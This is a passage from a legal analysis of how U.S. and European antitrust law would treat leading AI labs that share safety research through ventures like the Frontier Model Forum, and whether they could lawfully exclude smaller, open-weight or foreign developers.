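The case for admitting everyone also depends on what members do when they meet. The economist Michelle Sovinsky looked for evidence of collusion in companies' decisions to join research ventures. In 1993 the Justice Department expanded its leniency program, under which a cartel member that confesses first can escape criminal prosecution. The change made secret price-fixing riskier without making joint research less useful, so companies that joined ventures only for the research should have kept joining as before.

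In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2022), Sovinsky estimated that the change made companies less likely to join research ventures in telecommunications, computers and semiconductors, and oil refining. This suggests that some had valued the ventures partly as a way to collude. The evidence is indirect because it concerns decisions to join and does not identify a venture that fixed prices. Congress also extended the 1984 act to joint production in 1993, but that probably does not explain the decline, since it should have made joining more attractive.

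The estimates do not show that a larger venture is always more dangerous. Secret agreements are usually harder to keep among twenty companies than among three. But if the twenty are the whole industry, no outsider is left to undercut them or release a better product first. The smog agreement carried a similar risk even without price-fixing, because each carmaker could delay a device knowing that the others had promised not to announce one alone.

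This strengthens the case for giving outsiders access instead of membership. A sensor design and a license would let a company make a cheaper alarm without joining the venture, but it would depend on the members for the practical knowledge that a patent leaves out.

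## Could leading AI labs exclude smaller or open-weight developers?

Competing AI companies already share some safety research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, and the largest labs want to cooperate more closely. On the evidence available in late 2026, a developer shut out of a safety research venture would have trouble proving that customers had suffered. It would have a better case if members could block their own rivals from joining, or if customers or regulators began to require the venture's tests.

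### What the labs already share

The Forum dates from 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the members pay for it and their representatives make up its operating board. If that board rejected a competitor, a court would probably treat the decision as an agreement among the members, for the same reason that Section 1 applied to the football teams' licensing company.

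The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists three criteria for applicants:

1. *Capability.* The company must be able to develop frontier AI models or deploy them at scale.
2. *A record of safety.* It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, have a review process that can delay or stop a release, and support safety research.
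3. *Commitment.* It must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. In December 2026, a developer would need a model better than any that had been in wide use since December 2025, so it could trail the leaders by several months and still qualify.

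According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any startup or smaller company. These companies may never have applied, so their absence does not show that the Forum turned anyone away.

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories:

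- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also planned a trial of sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. This could help the members in a lawsuit, because an outsider that gets the information without joining has less to complain about. But if the members share with one non-member and refuse a similar one, they will have to explain why.

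Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works. A rejected company may therefore not know what it is missing, and it would struggle to describe its loss until a court made the members hand over documents.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together directly, testing each other's models for unsafe behavior. They tested only publicly available models, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased ones for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had also kept the Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers.

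### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

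On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports. They treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

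The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They may not need to, because under the engineers' case a sincere concern for safety does not justify an agreement to compete less. Proving that there was an agreement will be harder, since companies can publicly support the same policy without promising one another anything.

A slowdown agreement could lead labs to exclude competitors, though that is not the subject of *Buist*. Labs that agree to slow down have reason to fear being overtaken by a competitor that does not. If they then shut that competitor out of their safety research, a court might conclude that they were using the exclusion to enforce the slowdown. The labs would reduce this legal risk by keeping joint research separate from any discussion of when to release their models.

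Critics suspected the labs of trying to protect their lead. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) treated the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

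Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the rules, "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

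Supporters of relief reply that legal uncertainty also hurts small developers, since startups have less money for lawyers and fewer ways to cooperate than the Forum's members. Members of the Law Reform Institute, which had advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, made this argument in Just Security. Their article also lists the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, among the groups that asked the antitrust agencies for guidance. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks the labs need less help than the debate suggests. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives them several ways to work together on safety.

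Much of this disagreement comes from treating different kinds of cooperation as the same. Gomez's objection is strongest when the labs decide how fast everyone may develop AI or which models are safe enough to sell. It is weaker when they warn one another about a jailbreak, as long as they also warn companies like Cohere.

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would create two exemptions from antitrust law. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, to deal with listed security risks. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they notified the Justice Department first. The risks include help with weapons of mass destruction,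 loss of human control over AI, and theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for security, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving another purpose. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it.

The first exemption does not permit "boycotting", which the bill does not define. The House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment in June with the same limit. Private parties could still sue over anything the exemptions did not cover, so a developer left out of an information exchange could argue that the members were boycotting it. A court would have to rely on existing cases to decide.

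The bill does not apply this limit to the second exemption. Suppose four labs agree to release a powerful new model only to selected partners for three months, and leave out every company that publishes open-weight models. They could argue that they were limiting the use of AI to reduce a risk, which the second exemption allows. A rival could answer that they also wanted to protect their sales, and the exemption would not apply if that was a substantial purpose. But the rival could no longer win just by showing that the agreement was a boycott.

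Congress could close the gap by applying the ban on boycotts to both exemptions. Even without that change, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an anticompetitive agreement that was reasonably likely to increase security risks overall. That power might cover an exclusion that left smaller developers' models easier to misuse.

### A hypothetical venture with three assets

Suppose four leading labs set up a safety research venture. Each pays $50 million a year and lends it staff. They register it under the 1984 research act, so an excluded firm could recover only its actual losses. The venture has three assets:

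- *Research findings*, such as a training method that makes a model harder to trick.
- *Testing tools*, such as a simulated office network in which a model has many chances to break its instructions, and a secret set of questions about biological weapons.
- *Confidential access.* The members share records of attacks on their models, and they let one another test new models before release.

Two American companies ask to join at the start and offer to pay a reasonable share of the costs. The members reject both, though they cannot dismiss them as latecomers. One company is a small closed lab that sells hospitals a model running on its own servers. The other is an open-weight developer that gives its model away and earns money by running it for customers.

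#### Research findings

How much an outside developer needs the findings depends on whom they protect. A hospital will not buy a model if a malicious email can trick it into revealing patient records, so a developer that cannot prevent this will lose sales. But a method that stops a model from helping its user build a weapon mainly protects people who are not customers, so a developer without it may lose no sales and may even save money.

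Antitrust law may therefore give outsiders the weakest claim to some of the research that matters most to the public. The judge in the smog litigation similarly refused to use antitrust law to clean the air. Outsiders have a stronger claim if customers start to care about such risks, for instance because they could be liable for the harm.

Outsiders can often duplicate findings by doing their own research or using what members may publish. But some safety research takes a great deal of computing power, which is why Felstead lists shared computing as a form of cooperation that would help smaller labs. Outsiders can also form a second venture. In July 2026, technology companies started the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote safety and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). If such a group produced comparable research, the four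 labs could point to it as an alternative.

#### Testing tools

A small lab can write its own tests, although it would need to hire biologists to write good questions about biological weapons. But those tests cannot reproduce the venture's comparison with other models. If hospitals choose models by their scores on the venture's test, a high score on the lab's own test will not persuade them.

The members have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that had seen them could train its model to give the right answers without making it any safer. But the members can run the test on an outsider's model themselves and report only the score, so the need for secrecy does not explain a refusal to test.

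#### Confidential access

Outsiders have almost no way to duplicate the members' attack records, because these come from the members' own customers and servers. Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak that works on one member's model on Monday and tries it on other labs' models on Tuesday. The other members will have received a warning, but a small lab outside the venture will have only its own records, which cover attacks it has already suffered.

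The outsider can also contribute useful data, since attackers may try a new technique on it first. Meserole testified that the information needed to counter distillation "is distributed amongst a wide array of industry actors". A venture that turns down such data has to explain why, much as the Associated Press would have had to explain why it went without local news from papers that competed with its members.

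The members could most easily defend refusing to let a small lab test their unreleased models. The small lab does not need to test those models to sell its own. It does need somebody to test its model, but an independent evaluator could do that. Access would also give a competitor an early look at the members' products and a chance to train its own model on their answers. The members already take this risk with one another, though, so they would have to explain why they trust a large rival more than a small one.

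The leading labs would face less antitrust risk if each remained free to warn outsiders about attacks it had discovered by itself, whatever they decide about membership. A rule against such warnings would resemble the Associated Press's ban on members giving local news to non-members.

### Do the members have market power?

The market power of four labs with the best models depends on how easily their customers can switch. The gap between closed and open-weight models is useful evidence of this because customers can download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

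Just Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The gap in other kinds of work may be larger or smaller.

The members would argue that they cannot keep prices high for long when customers can get a nearly equivalent model from a competitor. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months in medical work, a hospital satisfied with a closed model in June could download a comparable one by the following January.

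The excluded companies can respond that some customers, such as a bank defending itself against attackers who already have the newest models, need those models too. They can also point out that a model a few months behind in ability can be much further behind in resisting manipulation, which the institute's estimate does not measure. Finally, some American customers may be unable or unwilling to use open-weight models from Chinese labs.

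Meserole told Congress that distillation had helped to cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. If open-weight developers have kept the gap small partly by copying closed models, they may compete less effectively once the labs learn to stop the copying. Members could also cite this testimony to argue that outsiders would free-ride. But his testimony concerns foreign labs, so it is no reason to suspect an American open-weight developer that has not copied anyone.

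A court would also have to decide whether to add the members' market shares together, which the appeals court in the 1994 Visa case did not do. The outsiders would object that the four labs made the decision as a group.

These facts do not clearly support a presumption of harm under *Northwest Wholesale*. The outsiders' best argument for one would be that the members have exclusive access to the attack records, and that the records are essential to effective competition. They would still need to show that companies without the records lose customers. A small lab's claim would probably fail if it already sells plenty of models without any warnings from the members.

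### The small lab and the open-weight developer

If a court applied the full rule of reason, the small closed lab would have to show that hospitals were worse off. Suppose it had been charging $8 for work that every member charged $10 for. If it then has to spend $3 more on protection against attacks and raises its price to $11, hospitals lose their cheapest option. But if two other small labs still charge $8, the hospitals have lost little, and the rejected lab will probably lose its case.

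The members' best argument for excluding a small lab is that it could leak their secrets. It may have no security team, so an attacker who could not break into a large member might break into the small lab instead. This risk is a reason to withhold unreleased models and detailed attack records, but a poor reason to withhold a short warning that describes a jailbreak without naming the customer or revealing how the member detected it.

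The open-weight developer might find it easier to prove harm to competition. Anyone can run its model, so dozens of companies can offer it to customers and compete on price. If the model falls behind in resisting attacks, customers may lose all those sellers at once. The members therefore also have a stronger motive to exclude the developer, which could make a court more suspicious of their reasons.

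Some of the research would be less useful to an open-weight developer. Just Security points out that a closed lab can monitor how people use its model and block misuse, but can't do this once someone has downloaded a model. Users can also cheaply retrain an open-weight model to answer questions it was trained to refuse. The developer could still use monitoring for models it hosts for customers, and benefiting less from the research is not much of a reason to exclude it.

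The members have a better argument about confidentiality. A published model can sometimes reveal material from its training, even if the research behind it is not published. If the developer trained on the members' attack records, users might extract parts of them, and nobody could recall the copies of the model. The members could reasonably forbid the developer to train a published model on confidential records. But the developer could still use the records to test its model, so this concern does not justify withholding them altogether.

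### Four membership rules compared

The members could have rejected the two applicants under several rules. A court would probably be most skeptical of a veto that let each member block its own competitors.

The members' best argument for a veto is that they are sharing secrets that could ruin them if misused. The lab that competes most closely with an applicant may know that the applicant has poached staff or copied models. If that lab could not keep the applicant out, it might share less, and the research would suffer. The applicant would answer that this lab also gains most from keeping it out. Instead of giving any lab a veto, the members could let an independent panel hear the evidence. In the Associated Press case, the closest precedent, the Court ruled against a less restrictive rule, under which AP's members could outvote a paper that opposed admitting a local rival. A court today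 would still expect proof of market power or harm to competition, so even a veto would not automatically be unlawful.

A ban on open-weight developers would be the next most vulnerable to an antitrust challenge. Its supporters could argue that safeguards are easy to remove from published models, so the venture's work would be wasted on them, and that models trained on confidential material could leak it. The risk of leaks is a reason for some restriction, but a ban goes too far because it would also exclude a developer that promised to keep the material out of its models, or one that only wanted the venture to test a model. If the members' objection is that open-weight models are dangerous and should not be used, they are making the engineers' argument and should take it to Congress.

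Such a ban would be even harder to defend if it also applied to members. A lab that published some of its models would have to stop in order to join. The labs would then have agreed not to sell a kind of product that competes with their own. That agreement would resemble the bans that Visa and Mastercard failed to defend in court in 2003. If the members exempted themselves, they could hardly claim that publishing a model makes a company unfit for the venture.

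A capability threshold is easier to justify. A company without an advanced model cannot offer one for the others to test, and it may not encounter new dangers until long after they do. The Justice Department recognized in 1980 that companies may cooperate because they have complementary skills. But a threshold keeps out firms that are trying to catch up, and those firms may need the research most. It is also easier to justify for some of the venture's assets than for others, because a small lab with little to contribute to tests of unreleased models can still report attacks and pay for research.

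Whether the members could exclude smaller or open-weight developers depends largely on where they set the threshold. Under the Forum's twelve-month definition, a developer six months behind the leaders would probably qualify if it had the necessary resources and met the other criteria. If only companies with one of the four highest-scoring models could join, the four founders would close the venture to everyone else. The founders would also have to apply the threshold to themselves, and a court would be suspicious if one fell to sixth place and remained a member.

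A security standard would be the safest rule, because it protects the information regardless of who competes with whom. A rejected company could still object that the standard was vague or needlessly expensive. For example, requiring guarded buildings and background checks costing $20 million a year may be reasonable for a company that stores a copy of an unreleased model, but not for one that only receives warnings about jailbreaks. The members could avoid this problem by setting a separate standard for each asset and having outside auditors apply it.

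Some of the Forum's safety criteria go beyond security. For example, an applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to society. The Forum could argue that companies that doubt the risks will contribute little to reducing them, but such companies can still keep secrets, pay their fees and report attacks. The requirement would probably exclude few applicants because it is clear and costs nothing to meet, but the members might struggle to show that it was reasonably necessary.

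### If customers or regulators require the tests

If nobody could sell a model to hospitals without passing the venture's test, the members would control something every competitor needed, even if their models were barely better than everyone else's. A developer could write its own test or join another venture, but that would help only if customers accepted the substitute.

Leading labs could exclude rivals in several ways. If each hospital independently decides to require the test, that is lawful, but the venture's members would have great difficulty justifying a refusal to test a rival's model. The members would be in a worse position if they enforced the requirement themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computers on which other companies run models. If they agreed not to host any model that had failed the test, this would closely resemble the conduct of the gas companies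 that allegedly refused to supply gas for an unapproved burner.

The leading labs have been planning something close to compulsory testing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The plan did not yet specify how the authority would enforce its standards.

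Certified auditors would remove one source of conflict, because the labs would not decide whether to test a rival's model. But the labs could still influence what the auditors tested for. For example, the standard might require every developer to be able to shut down its model within an hour of discovering a serious fault. A closed lab could do this by switching off its servers, but an open-weight developer could not, because it does not control the copies people have downloaded.

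The members could defend such a standard by pointing to models that help people carry out cyberattacks, where a quick shutdown might prevent harm. An open-weight developer could reply that a model that only summarizes medical notes does not need a quick shutdown. A narrower rule would be easier to defend, as with the height limit for plastic conduit. It could cover only models with proven dangerous capabilities, and independent experts could write it.

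The labs modeled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers under federal securities law and the supervision of a federal agency. The labs also wanted federal oversight at first, but decided to go ahead without it after a draft White House order stalled. Their authority would therefore lack the kind of statute that might have excused the stock exchange in *Silver*. It would be closer to the office-supply cooperative, which had to defend its decisions under ordinary antitrust law.

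Companies may lobby a government to require the test by law, and they would generally not be liable for sales that a rival lost because of that law. They could still be liable for refusing to run the required test. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government could protect safety cooperation from federal antitrust law. Under Supreme Court precedent, however, the state would have to adopt a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervise the companies, so it could not simply authorize four labs to decide which of their competitors may sell AI.

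## Foreign developers and European competition law

A Canadian, French or Chinese developer that the four labs rejected would have to prove everything an American applicant would, and also that American antitrust law covers its loss. If it sells its models in Europe, it could also complain there. European law would make some refusals easier to defend than American law does, and others harder.

### When a foreign company can sue in the United States

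The Clayton Act lets companies formed under foreign law sue for damages just as American ones can, so the main question is where the harm happened. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 removes most foreign commerce, other than imports, from the Sherman Act unless the conduct meets two conditions:

1. It has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on trade within the United States, on imports, or on an American exporter's business.
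2. That effect "gives rise to" the claim.

These rules are in the U.S. Code section *Conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations*. If a plaintiff can show an effect only on American exports, it can sue only for injury to an export business in the United States. A foreign developer will therefore usually need to show an effect on imports or on trade within the United States.

The second condition defeats many foreign plaintiffs. *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* was about a worldwide vitamin cartel. In its brief, the Department of Justice asked whether the Sherman Act covers foreign plaintiffs whose injuries do not arise from effects on American commerce. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that foreign buyers could not sue over harm abroad that was independent of the harm to Americans.

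A case about USB connectors comes closer to a dispute over a joint venture. Lotes, a Taiwanese company with factories in China, helped develop the USB 3.0 standard alongside its competitors Hon Hai and Foxconn. All the contributors had promised to license any patents needed for the standard free of charge to companies that adopted it. Lotes said it spent months asking Hon Hai for a license and never received a draft. In July 2012 a Foxconn company sued two Lotes subsidiaries in China, seeking to stop two important factories from making some of the connectors and to have stock and equipment destroyed.

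In *Lotes Co., Ltd. v. Hon Hai Precision Industry Co* (2014), Lotes argued that its elimination would raise connector prices and that American computer buyers would pay the increase. The Second Circuit accepted that an effect can be "direct" without being immediate, as long as the conduct is a reasonably close cause. Lotes still lost because the effect on Americans had to be a proximate cause of its injury, as Wolters Kluwer's *Second Circuit Clarifies Application of Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act* explains. Here the injury would come first, when competitors drove Lotes out of business in China, and American prices would rise afterward.

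The trial court had declined to hear Lotes's separate claim for breach of contract, so no court decided it. That claim may have suited Lotes better, because a venture that promises licenses to every company adopting its standard may owe a foreign company a license under contract law even if antitrust law does not help that company.

A Russian drug maker, Biocad, failed for a different reason. It accused Roche and other companies of price fixing and other misconduct in Russia, intended to keep Biocad out of the American market for cancer drugs once the exclusivity period for Roche's drugs ended. In *Biocad JSC v. F. Hoffmann-La Roche* (2019), the Second Circuit held that conduct falls under the rule for imports only if it affects the import market immediately, so intending to affect it later is not enough. Biocad could not rely on the exception for effects on American commerce on appeal because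 it had told the trial court that the exception was irrelevant.

These plaintiffs complained about what happened in China and Russia. A Canadian lab that already sells to American hospitals would have a much stronger claim if four American companies, meeting in California, refused to admit it. Suppose the refusal costs the lab $6 million in profits from American hospitals and $4 million from Canadian ones. It could claim the $6 million if it proved the rest of its case, but probably not the $4 million. A French lab with no American customers would be in a position like Biocad's, unless it could show that it was ready to enter the American market and that the refusal stopped it.

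An open-weight developer may also struggle to show that it lost much in the United States. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Amazon, Microsoft and smaller companies can all offer Chinese open-weight models to their customers. If these hosts had to drop a model, their American customers might suffer, but a Chinese lab that earns nothing from the hosts would have lost little in the country. The lab's American users might have a better claim, although they would have to show that the refusal caused them to pay more.

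### What foreign members would cost the venture

The members might worry that admitting a foreign lab would expose them to triple damages. Registered ventures normally owe only actual damages, but Congress added a condition about foreign ownership when it extended the 1984 research act to joint production in 1993. The Justice Department's guide to the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* explains that the condition, in 15 U.S.C. 4306, applies only to a venture's production of a product, process or service. To keep the limit on damages for production:

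- the main production facilities must be in the United States or its territories;
- everyone who controls a member, and the member itself, must be American or come from a country whose law treats Americans as well as its own people in antitrust matters concerning joint production.

A venture that only does research can admit a foreign lab without losing the limit on damages, but it must report the new member to the government within 90 days to keep that protection. It must give each company's name and the location of its head office. A production venture must also report the nationality of its members and of whoever controls them.

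The distinction could matter if the four labs began selling their safety test to hospitals and other developers, because a court might regard that as producing a service. Even then, most countries meet the condition through treaties with the United States. China has neither a free trade agreement nor a bilateral investment treaty with the United States, so a venture with a Chinese member might have to rely on other agreements or on China's own competition law. If neither met the condition, the venture would lose its protection from triple damages for production, but it would not become illegal.

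### When the law forbids sharing

American export controls may prevent the venture from giving a foreign developer the technology it wants. Whether a company needs a license to send technology abroad depends on what the technology is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign companies that cannot receive even ordinary American technology without a license, and in January 2025 it added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu.

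The controls generally do not cover information that is already public. If the venture publishes a training method that makes models harder to trick, a Chinese lab can read about it. Secret questions about biological weapons are more likely to contain controlled technology. Whether the controls cover access to an unreleased model depends on the form of access, because letting a lab send questions to a model is different from handing over its parameters.

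In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a rule requiring licenses to export the parameters of the most powerful closed AI models. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Members that turned away a foreign lab in late 2026 therefore could not use that rule as a defense and would have to identify a control that covered the particular item and was in force when they refused.

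If an export control forbids the transfer, the members have not chosen to exclude anyone, and a court would not order them to break the law. If the law allows the transfer, refusing is the members' own decision, and they need another reason for it. If the transfer requires a license, a court might ask why the venture did not apply for one, especially if its members routinely obtain licenses for their own foreign engineers. But an application could take too long when the venture needs to share an urgent warning about an attack.

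The members also cannot use a narrow export control to justify a general ban on sharing with foreign labs. A rule against exporting the biological questions does not justify withholding a two-line warning about a jailbreak. If the members answer that China should not have better AI, they are making a decision that belongs to Congress and the Commerce Department. The engineers made a similar argument about public safety in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, and the Supreme Court rejected it.

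### A Chinese lab and a Canadian one

Members could still have good reasons of their own for refusing a Chinese lab. The Manhattan Institute points out that Chinese developers are subject to Beijing's laws. If the Chinese government could make a lab hand over the venture's attack records, the other members might stop contributing them. The members may also be working on a way to detect distillation that would be much less useful once the companies copying their models knew how it worked.

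Both reasons concern the venture's own work, so a court could weigh them. The second depends on the evidence against the particular applicant, since a lab's nationality does not show that it has copied anyone. Neither reason applies to findings the members intend to publish anyway.

Withholding a fix can also hurt the venture's own country. The Manhattan Institute cites testing that found Chinese open-weight models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. An American company that runs one of these Chinese models would be safer if the model's developer received a warning. The institute instead proposes giving developers an American alternative. Labs that used the antitrust exemption they have requested from Congress would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

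The case for excluding a Canadian or European lab is much weaker. Exports to Canada have long been exempt from most American licensing requirements. Cohere, whose chief executive accused the American labs of forming a cartel, is based in Toronto. If it met the venture's security standard and offered to pay its share, the members would struggle to justify excluding it because of its location. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Google could hardly argue that confidential safety research must stay in the United States.

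A rule admitting only American companies would be a poor substitute for a security standard, because it would exclude a careful lab in Toronto and admit a careless one in Texas. The members could instead ask every applicant who owns it, where it stores confidential data and which governments can demand that data.

### Europe's exemption for joint research

European competition law has two main prohibitions, both in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 bans agreements that restrict competition, unless they bring benefits that consumers share and restrict no more than those benefits require. Article 102 bans a dominant company from abusing its position. Both can apply to American companies whose conduct affects competition in the EU.

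The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) exempts many research agreements in advance, so partners that meet its conditions do not have to prove that their particular agreement does more good than harm. The regulation runs for twelve years from July 2023. Partners that compete with each other qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent when they sign, according to Taylor Wessing's *New block exemption regulation for research and development agreements* (2023). If the partners also exploit the results together, the exemption lasts for seven years after the first sale, and longer if their share stays low enough.

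The four leading labs together would probably hold more than 25 percent of any market limited to advanced models. But the 25 percent limit applies only if the partners compete in products that the research could improve or replace. The regulation gives research that is "not yet targeted at a specific objective" as an example of work outside the limit. Early studies of how models form goals might fall outside it, but a method for stopping jailbreaks would improve products the labs already sell.

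If a venture exceeds the limit, its members would have to assess their agreement individually, but the venture would not be illegal or even presumed illegal. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission warns that a research agreement can shut out third parties if one of the partners has market power.

The regulation protects members much more than outsiders. Every partner must have full access to the final results, for further research and commercial use, as soon as they become available. Partners can charge one another for access, but not so much that the price effectively prevents it. If they do not exploit the results jointly, each must also share any earlier know-how that is indispensable for using the results. The four labs therefore could not claim the exemption if they admitted a small French lab but kept the best results from it. If they never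 admitted the French lab, the regulation would give it no rights.

### Writing a standard without rivals

European law becomes stricter if the venture writes a test that the rest of the industry is expected to pass. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines*, the Commission's 2023 guidelines treat an agreement that uses a standard to exclude actual or potential competitors as restricting competition by its very nature. An authority can therefore find a restriction without analyzing the agreement's effects. In the United States, a rejected company would have to prove harm or meet the conditions in *Northwest Wholesale*.

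Most standards are not designed to exclude anyone. For these, Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* describes four conditions in the Commission's earlier guidelines of 2011. An agreement on a standard would normally be lawful if:

1. anyone could take part in setting the standard;
2. the procedure was transparent;
3. nobody had to comply with the standard;
4. outsiders could use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

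Four labs that wrote a test in private would not have met the first two conditions. In 2023 the Commission relaxed its position on open participation, according to a copy of its announcement published by IEU Monitoring. This could help a safety venture, because it cannot keep test questions secret if it writes them in a meeting open to everyone. The labs could still publish what the test measures and how they score it, and let other developers comment on both.

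The members would also be safer if developers had a real choice of tests. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that a standard is not anticompetitive if those who set it lack market power because of competition from other voluntary standards. If every European hospital insisted on the four labs' test, the members would lose this protection.

### The night trains through the Channel Tunnel

A European court considered whether competitors that build something together must supply outsiders on equal terms in a case about European Night Services. The national railways of Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands set up the company in the early 1990s to run overnight trains through the Channel Tunnel on four routes. The cost of its special carriages rose from £136.7 million to £158 million, and the railways financed them over twenty years.

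At the time, companies asked the Commission for individual exemptions for agreements like this one. Clifford Chance's *The great train victory* describes how this system gave the Commission an incentive to find a restriction of competition, because it could then attach conditions to the exemption. In 1994 the Commission exempted the night train agreement for eight years, on condition that the railways supplied any competing operator with locomotives, crews and train paths (slots on the track) on the same technical and financial terms. No outside company had responded when the Commission invited comments on the plan.

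In *European Night Services v Commission* (1998), the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, annulled the decision because the Commission had not shown that the venture restricted competition. The trains competed with planes, coaches and cars, and the Commission itself estimated that they would carry no more than 7 to 8 percent of travelers in either market it had defined. The court added that the partners' assets are essential only if competitors have no viable alternative, for instance because a substitute would cost too much or take too long to create.

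The locomotives did not meet this test, since anyone could buy or rent them. The Commission objected that only the four railways had any. The court answered that being the first to buy them did not make the railways the only companies able to do so. European law already gave competing groups of railways a right to use the tracks.

The court also thought the exemption was too short. The benefits depended on a large and risky investment, so the Commission should have considered how long the railways needed to earn a proper return. By then the risk was clear, because the company had given up all its planned routes except London to Amsterdam and Cologne.

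The judgment does not protect every joint venture from a duty to share. The court criticized the Commission's reasoning and evidence, and said that a refusal to supply locomotives might have mattered if the market had been limited to rail travel. The four AI labs would have a larger market share than the night trains did, and an outsider cannot rent their attack records as it could a locomotive. But if a French lab could write equally good test questions within a year at a reasonable cost, the judgment would support the members' refusal to share theirs.

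American law could give the French lab a better chance. The European court took its test from cases about single dominant companies and applied it to a joint venture, much as Balto proposed for payment networks. The U.S. Supreme Court is stricter with groups than with single companies, and in the Associated Press case it did not require the news service to be indispensable. If the members had market power, an American court could consider the French lab's claim even though it had an alternative, provided the alternative was bad enough to harm competition.

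### The charging app that Google refused

European law now requires a single dominant company to share more than American law does. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched an app in Italy called JuicePass, which helps drivers find and reserve charging stations for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused. It had templates that let developers of certain types of app connect to the system, but none for charging apps. It first said only media and messaging apps were compatible, and later cited security and the need to ration its engineers' time. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

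Google relied on a 1998 case in which Bronner, an Austrian newspaper publisher, sought to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a dominant company had to share such a facility only if the rival's business could not do without it. JuicePass did not meet that condition because it could exist without Android Auto.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that if a dominant company built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be abusive even if the platform only makes an app more attractive. The refusal can harm competition even if the app continues to grow without access. Luther's *ECJ facilitates enforcement of claims of app providers against dominant platforms* (2025) describes the ruling as a departure from the Bronner test. Ashurst's *Does the Essential Facilities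 Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?* stresses that an authority must still show that the refusal could have anticompetitive effects.

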